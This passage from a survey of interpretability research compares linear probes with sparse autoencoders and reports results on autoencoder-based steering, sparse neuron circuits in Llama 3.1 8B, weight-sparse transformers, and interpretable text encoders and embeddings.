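If we have labels, a probe on the original vectors usually reads a category better than an autoencoder does. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) made artificial vectors with known features. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Only the probes were trained on labels, so the gap shows how much worse detection is without them. On real data, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) found that a new autoencoder design improved only marginally on older ones across 113 datasets, which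 fits earlier evidence that autoencoder features offer little advantage on these datasets.

The main argument for autoencoders is that they can reveal categories nobody thought to label, but that requires the items to be real features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real vectors, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which the directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values:

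| Test | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The result doesn't prove that the trained items are meaningless, since the random versions could still learn their other parts.

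#### Steering with items from the list

To steer with an autoencoder, we choose some items, give each a strength, and add the weighted sum of their directions to the model's vectors. The items make this sum easier to describe, but adding it can still change every coordinate of the residual stream.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to make Llama 3.1 8B ask one of seven types of question, such as those about causes or alternatives. The autoencoder had 65,536 items for vectors with 4,096 coordinates. The method measures how often each item is active in examples of the target type, then repeatedly adds the item that would bring the model's pattern of activity closest to the target pattern. It excludes items that would disturb ordinary text too much.

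At the best strength, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended type for four of the seven types, and about 60% to 70% for the other three. The method did better than an earlier autoencoder method on six types. Fluency fell at high strengths, and it began to fall at lower strengths for questions about causes or evidence. The main comparisons were with the earlier method and with instructions in the prompt, so they don't show whether a plain difference of means would have worked as well. Morise also cites evidence that the easiest items to interpret aren't always the best for steering.

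### Circuits in the model's own neurons

Before training an autoencoder, it makes sense to check whether the model already has units that are sparse enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour. As neurons, they used the units after the nonlinearity and before the layer projects them back into the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output, where no nonlinearity makes the axes special.

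The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank the units, and 40 other pairs for testing. They kept only the top-ranked units, the circuit, active as usual and fixed all the others at their average values. If the margin in favor of the correct verb stayed the same, the circuit was sufficient. They also fixed the circuit's units at their averages to check that the margin disappeared.

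In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly. Circuits of autoencoder items were no smaller than circuits of neurons.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

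These results weaken the case for using autoencoders by default, but they concern behaviours rather than categories. For example, two hundred neurons can determine a verb's form while thousands of others also carry information about whether the subject is plural. According to the paper, a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The results also don't apply to coordinates of the residual stream or to text embeddings.

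### Models trained to be easier to read

The most invasive option is to train a model to be sparse from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights, the numbers that connect units, are exactly zero. The training method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and gradually reduces their number, so each neuron receives input from few others. Circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

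*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could understand many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Comparing models with the same loss hides the fact that, at a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model worse at its tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a trade-off that improves with size, since a larger sparse model can have simpler circuits at the same level of performance. Training a sparse model also doesn't directly explain an existing model, although *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training one together with linear maps that connect it to an ordinary model.

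Text encoders can have readable parts too. *iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) describes an encoder that gives each token eight fixed "sense" vectors and represents a text as a weighted mixture of them. After training on examples of writing styles, it identified styles with 38.3% accuracy, compared with 31.6% for an ordinary encoder trained on the same data. It had about 14% more parameters than the ordinary encoder and ran about 2% slower.

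The gain depended on clear labels. When the training examples were labelled only by author, iBERT scored 7% to 8% on a test that sets style against content, while the ordinary encoder scored 28%. Anand and colleagues suggest that the ordinary encoder used topic as a clue to style. On longer texts, iBERT was also worse at telling whether two texts had the same author.

A more literal approach is to make each dimension the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the input mention time?" In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions at four levels of detail, from 213 at the broadest to 13,914 at the most specific. Embeddings with more questions worked better for judging similarity, grouping texts and finding documents, but people had to read more questions to understand a result. The third level,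 with 3,462 questions, seemed the best compromise.

Linking each specific question to a broader one further reduced the number of questions to read. The embedding keeps its detailed answers, but a reader can see one question about insects instead of several about particular kinds of flies.

The questions still describe only what each dimension should represent. A small model predicts the answers from an ordinary dense embedding, so it can confuse a property with others that usually occur with it. These dimensions need the same tests on new data as any other labelled dimension.
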